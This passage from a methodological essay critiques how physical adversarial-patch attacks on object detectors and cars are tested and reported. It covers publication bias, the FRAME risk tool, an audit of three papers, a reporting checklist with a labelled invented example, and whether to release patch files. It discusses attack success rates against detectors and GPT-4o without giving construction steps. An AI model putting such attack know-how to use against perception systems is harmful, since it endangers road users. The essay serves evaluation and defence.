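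The close match for FTE is weaker evidence than it looks. Over 30 meters, the rebuilt version hid the sign in fewer than half of the frames, and even in its best five-meter range it hid the sign in only 88.9 percent. Either the original test covered an especially favorable part of the approach, or something else differed between the two tests. The rebuilt version's transfer rate was also 54 points below the published one, but the two rates come from different models and conditions, so the gap doesn't show that the original figure was wrong. Still, without the original patch file, nobody can tell whether FTE failed on the commercial cars because the attack is weak there or because the rebuilt version differs from the original.

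Missing code is common in security research. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) cites a study by Olszewski and colleagues of nearly 750 machine-learning papers from four leading security conferences. Only 40 percent of the papers came with code or other materials, and 44 percent of those materials ran, or about 18 percent of all the papers. Conferences had introduced committees to check submitted materials, but the study found no statistically significant improvement. These checks are optional and usually happen after a paper is accepted.

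To check a filmed attack, other groups need the original video and the patch file as well as working code. With the video, another group can check the scoring in an afternoon. With the patch file, it can print and film the same pattern to test whether the result holds with another camera and on another street. If the group has only the paper, it has to rebuild the attack, and a different result could come from the pattern, the filming or the scoring.

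### Failures that nobody publishes

Bagley and colleagues computed their patches on YOLO v2 and tested them on other detectors. In digital tests, one patch reduced DETR's average precision to 49 percent, compared with 78 percent for a random pattern. They repeated the transfer tests physically but wrote that the results "were not good enough to be reported." In the same paper, they criticized earlier studies for presenting isolated successes.

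The sentence is useful because it shows that the physical tests took place and went badly, which readers usually can't learn when a paper omits results. But it leaves out which detectors the group tested, at what distances, and whether the patches had a weak effect or none. Another group that wants to know how well such patches transfer has only the digital figures.

If many researchers leave out their poor physical results, the published average becomes too high. Suppose ten patches each succeed in 80 percent of digital tests. When printed, five succeed in 60 percent of frames and five in 5 percent, for an average of 32.5 percent. If researchers publish all the digital results but only the five good physical ones, the published physical average is 60 percent. Printing then appears to lower the success rate by 20 percentage points, when it actually lowers it by 47.5. More studies with the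 same omissions would make the 60 percent figure look more certain but no more accurate.

The size of the effect in patch research is unknown, but researchers in other fields have measured similar ones. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) describes a comparison of ordinary psychology papers with Registered Reports, which are guaranteed publication whatever the result. Of the 152 ordinary papers, 96 percent had positive results, compared with 44 percent of the 71 Registered Reports. Part of the gap may arise because researchers choose Registered Reports for riskier ideas.

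McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, found a second source of bias in research that applies machine learning to equations for fluids. Of 82 articles, 93 percent claimed that machine learning beat standard methods, but 79 percent of those claims relied on comparison with a weak baseline. Patch studies run the same risk when they rebuild or adapt an older attack for comparison. Guo and colleagues, for example, took an older attack called IAP, which was designed for object detectors, and adapted it to a different kind of model. In their physical test, it scored zero on every model.

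### How FRAME reuses published rates

Published rates also enter risk assessments. Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025), in *FRAME*, present a tool that ranks possible attacks on a company's AI system. The owner answers questions about the system, and the tool looks up success rates for similar attacks in a database of published papers. It keeps digital and physical rates separate. If it finds no exact match, it looks for looser matches and calculates a weighted average:

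estimated success rate = (*w*₁*B*₁ + *w*₂*B*₂ + …) ÷ (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + …)

Each *B* is the average published rate in one group of records, and closer matches get a larger weight *w*. The tool multiplies this rate by a score from 0 to 1 for how feasible the attack is. It does so for the digital and the physical version, and combines the two likelihoods:

overall likelihood = 1 − (1 − digital likelihood) × (1 − physical likelihood)

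The final risk score is ten times the overall likelihood times an impact score, with a maximum of 10.

An error in a published rate therefore passes directly into the risk score. For example, YOLO v2 missed the RP2 stop sign in an average of 71.2 percent of frames, only 4.8 points more than for a clean sign. If only a physical attack is possible, with a feasibility of 0.5 and an impact score of 1, the raw rate gives a risk score of 3.6 out of 10, while the attack gain of 4.8 points gives 0.2. Averaging many records would reduce the effect of one such error, but not of an error that most of the records share.

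Shapira and colleagues used GPT-4o to extract the records from papers. Their listed fields cover the type of attack, the model, the dataset, the test environment and the success rates, but not the clean failure rate, the distances or the number of runs. They checked 50 records by hand and gave them an average accuracy score of 0.8. They included only papers from high-impact venues, which keeps out some poor work but may strengthen the bias toward successful attacks. The database also can't include physical tests that researchers chose not to report.

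Three outside experts rated the tool's overall accuracy at 9 out of 10 on average over six real systems, none of which was a vehicle or a robot. The ratings suggest that the experts found the rankings sensible, but a ranking can be right even if all the success rates in it are too high. For a filmed attack, a system's owner would do better to replace the looked-up rate with one measured on their own camera and model.

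### Three recent tests compared

The audit below covers the physical parts of three papers from 2025 and 2026. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a hiding attack called AdvAD.

| | PhysPatch (Guo and colleagues) | AdvAD (Zhu and colleagues) | Cut-out tests (Bagley and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
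| Clips or scenes | 10 photographed scenes | Not stated | Six cut-outs; number of clips not stated |
| Frames scored | 10 results per attack and model | Not stated | "A number of frames" |
| Clean control | Not stated for the physical test | Before-and-after pictures, no rate | Black screen and random noise |
| Distances | Not stated | Not stated | 2–9 m |
| Intervals | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
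| Released footage | Sample pictures | Sample pictures | Sample pictures and a demonstration video |
| Reported result | 1 to 3 successes in 10 | "High attack success rates" | Mean confidence for each patch |

Guo and colleagues give exact counts, which lets readers calculate the uncertainty. On four models, their printed patches succeeded in 3, 2, 1 and 2 of the ten scenes, while the digital versions succeeded in 5, 5, 2 and 3. For 3 successes in 10 independent scenes, the exact 95 percent confidence interval runs from 7 to 65 percent. They conclude that their method consistently outperforms the others, but on the first model it succeeded three times and the strongest rival once. If the two attacks were equally good, four successes in 20 trials would split at least this unevenly 58 percent of the time.

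Zhu and colleagues report no success rate for their physical tests. Their digital tests are more careful and include gray, white and random-noise patches. On one large collection of pictures, the detectors' mean average precision was 50 to 56 percent with these patches and 28 percent with AdvAD. The abstract states that AdvAD outperforms earlier attacks in both digital and real-world settings, but the physical pictures show scenes only with and without the group's own patch. They show that the patch can work in print, but include no other attack for comparison.

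A small test can still be informative if its results are reported in full. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) reports a pilot with only four conditions, but lists the distance, angle, object, predicted label and confidence for each. The detector found the unpatched bottle with over 90 percent confidence, but labeled the patched one a chair in one condition and a television in another. In the other two, it reported a bottle in the wrong place, with confidences of 0.41 and 0.81. Readers can therefore apply their own definition of success. The attack succeeded in two of the four conditions if any "bottle" label counts as a detection, in three if the label must have a confidence of at least 0.5, and in all four if the box must also be in the right place.

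### What to report, and why

| Item | Reason |
|---|---|
| Attack goal, model version, confidence threshold and overlap rule | The same output can count as a success under one rule and a failure under another. |
| The formula, including what the total counts | Researchers use "attack success rate" for several different calculations. |
| The main measure, chosen before filming | With five measures to choose from, one will often look good by chance. |
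| Start and end distances, frame sampling and exclusions | Extra distant frames can raise a hiding attack's rate without any change to the patch. |
| Camera path, speed and a log of positions | Others need them to film the same views or to match clean and attacked frames. |
| Camera, exposure and light level | Blur or glare can make a patch fail, and darkness can hide the object without one. |
| Size, material and number of prints, and how the testers chose the pattern | The best of 20 patterns says little about a typical one. |
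| Clean and random-patch controls | They separate the effect of the pattern from ordinary misses and from covering the object. |
| Results for each distance bin | One average can hide a range in which the attack never works. |
| Successes and frames for each run, with an interval based on runs | Thousands of similar frames can make a chance result look certain. |
| The system's response and the rule for judging it | A missed frame may have no effect on what the car does. |
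| Every model, patch and condition tested, including failures | Readers can't otherwise tell a typical result from a selected one. |
| Raw video and the model's output for each frame | Others can correct a scoring mistake or apply a different rule. |

Some of these items take only a sentence to report. *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* reports sampling frames from when the patch became visible, at about 30 meters, until the vehicle passed it. Other items need equipment that many groups already have. For part of *Street-Legal Physical-World Adversarial Rim for License Plates*, the researchers filmed with a drone and recorded distances and heights with its built-in GPS and altimeter.

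The matched photographs taken by Yuan and Zhang show why separate bins matter. The patches almost never worked in a range of distances and angles, but the overall rate hid this. Shrestha and colleagues show how to report a result that didn't hold up. When new runs of their search contradicted part of an earlier ranking, they published both the ranking and the new results, and told readers which conclusion to drop.

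The following invented results show the minimum that a paper on a hiding attack could report for one stop sign, one printed patch and one car on one afternoon. The car approached at 20 miles per hour, and the testers alternated the three conditions. They used a public detector to score every frame taken between 45 and 5 meters from the sign, about 1,340 per condition.

| Invented test | Clean sign | Random patch | Adversarial patch | Attack gain, in points (95% interval by run) |
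|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed at 35–45 m | 40% | 46% | 88% | 48 (35 to 61) |
| Missed at 25–35 m | 12% | 18% | 74% | 62 (47 to 75) |
| Missed at 15–25 m | 2% | 5% | 51% | 49 (31 to 66) |
| Missed at 5–15 m | 0% | 1% | 22% | 22 (7 to 39) |
| Average of the four bins | 13.5% | 17.5% | 58.8% | 45 (34 to 56) |
| Number of runs | 10 | 10 | 10 | |
| Runs in which the car never displayed the sign | 0 | 0 | 2 | |
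| Raw video released | 10 clips | 10 clips | 10 clips | |

The patch clearly affected the public detector, and most of the effect came from its pattern, since the random patch added only four points to the average miss rate. Its effect on the car is much less certain. With two failures in ten attacked runs, the exact 95 percent confidence interval for the failure rate is 3 to 56 percent. If the patch had no effect and two of the 20 clean and attacked runs had failed by chance, both would have been attacked runs 24 percent of the time. A paper that reported only the 58.8 percent would have omitted the most important uncertainty, which is whether the patch affected the car.

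### What full reporting costs

Most of the work is filming. Adding runs with a random patch to a test that already has clean and attacked runs increases the filming by half, and outdoor testers may run out of steady light. Testers with only one afternoon would do better to test fewer patches than to drop the controls, because results without a clean control may be impossible to interpret.

Releasing the results takes less work, because the scored footage from all 30 runs in the invented test lasts just over two minutes. Blurring faces and license plates takes longer, and testers should check that it doesn't change the detector's output. Footage without a patch can also save others work. In the license-plate study, the researchers reused 358 patch-free photographs, taken from known positions, as backgrounds for their digital tests.

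Whether to publish the patch file is a harder question, because anyone with a printer could use it. Guo and colleagues let only authorized researchers handle their patches and removed them promptly after each test. Wang and colleagues reported the two successful attacks to the manufacturer of the affected car and agreed not to identify the cars they had tested. Withholding the cars' identities protects drivers, but it also prevents other groups from repeating the tests on the same models.

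The reasons for withholding a patch file are strongest when the patch works on a product in use and the manufacturer hasn't yet fixed the weakness. They are weaker when the patch fools only an old public detector, especially if the paper already explains how to compute one. Withholding the file also harms safety, because manufacturers and researchers can't test their defenses against the original pattern. Giving manufacturers time to respond before releasing it is often a reasonable compromise, although software in older cars may never be updated.

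Testers who withhold the patch can still publish the scoring code, the model's output for every frame and the control footage. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) recommends that researchers treat each form of openness separately, stating which ones they provided and why they didn't provide the others. The attacked footage is riskier to publish because a sharp close-up of a patch is nearly a copy of it. Blurring the patch would prevent others from rerunning the detector, so supervised access to the original video is better.

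### Questioning a published rate

Readers rarely have all this information, so it helps to start with the questions that can rule out a comparison at once:

1. **Did a camera film the attack?** PhysPatch's success rate of 40.3 percent against GPT-4o comes from 992 digitally altered pictures. With printed patches, the result was 2 of 10.
2. **What does the rate count?** A share of frames can't be compared directly with a share of runs, or with a share of drives in which one frame was enough.
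3. **How often did the model fail without the attack?** If nobody measured this, a high rate for a hiding attack could consist mostly of ordinary misses.
4. **Which distances did the testers count?** A high rate matters little if the attack fails where the car has to recognize the sign or brake.
5. **How many separate runs and prints were there?** The number of frames can't answer this.
6. **What did the whole system do?** Without a system-level test, the result applies only to the model.
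7. **What did the researchers leave out?** Papers seldom say, but readers can compare the lists of models in the digital and physical results. If a detector appears only in the digital results, the physical test may have failed or may never have taken place, and it is worth asking the researchers which.
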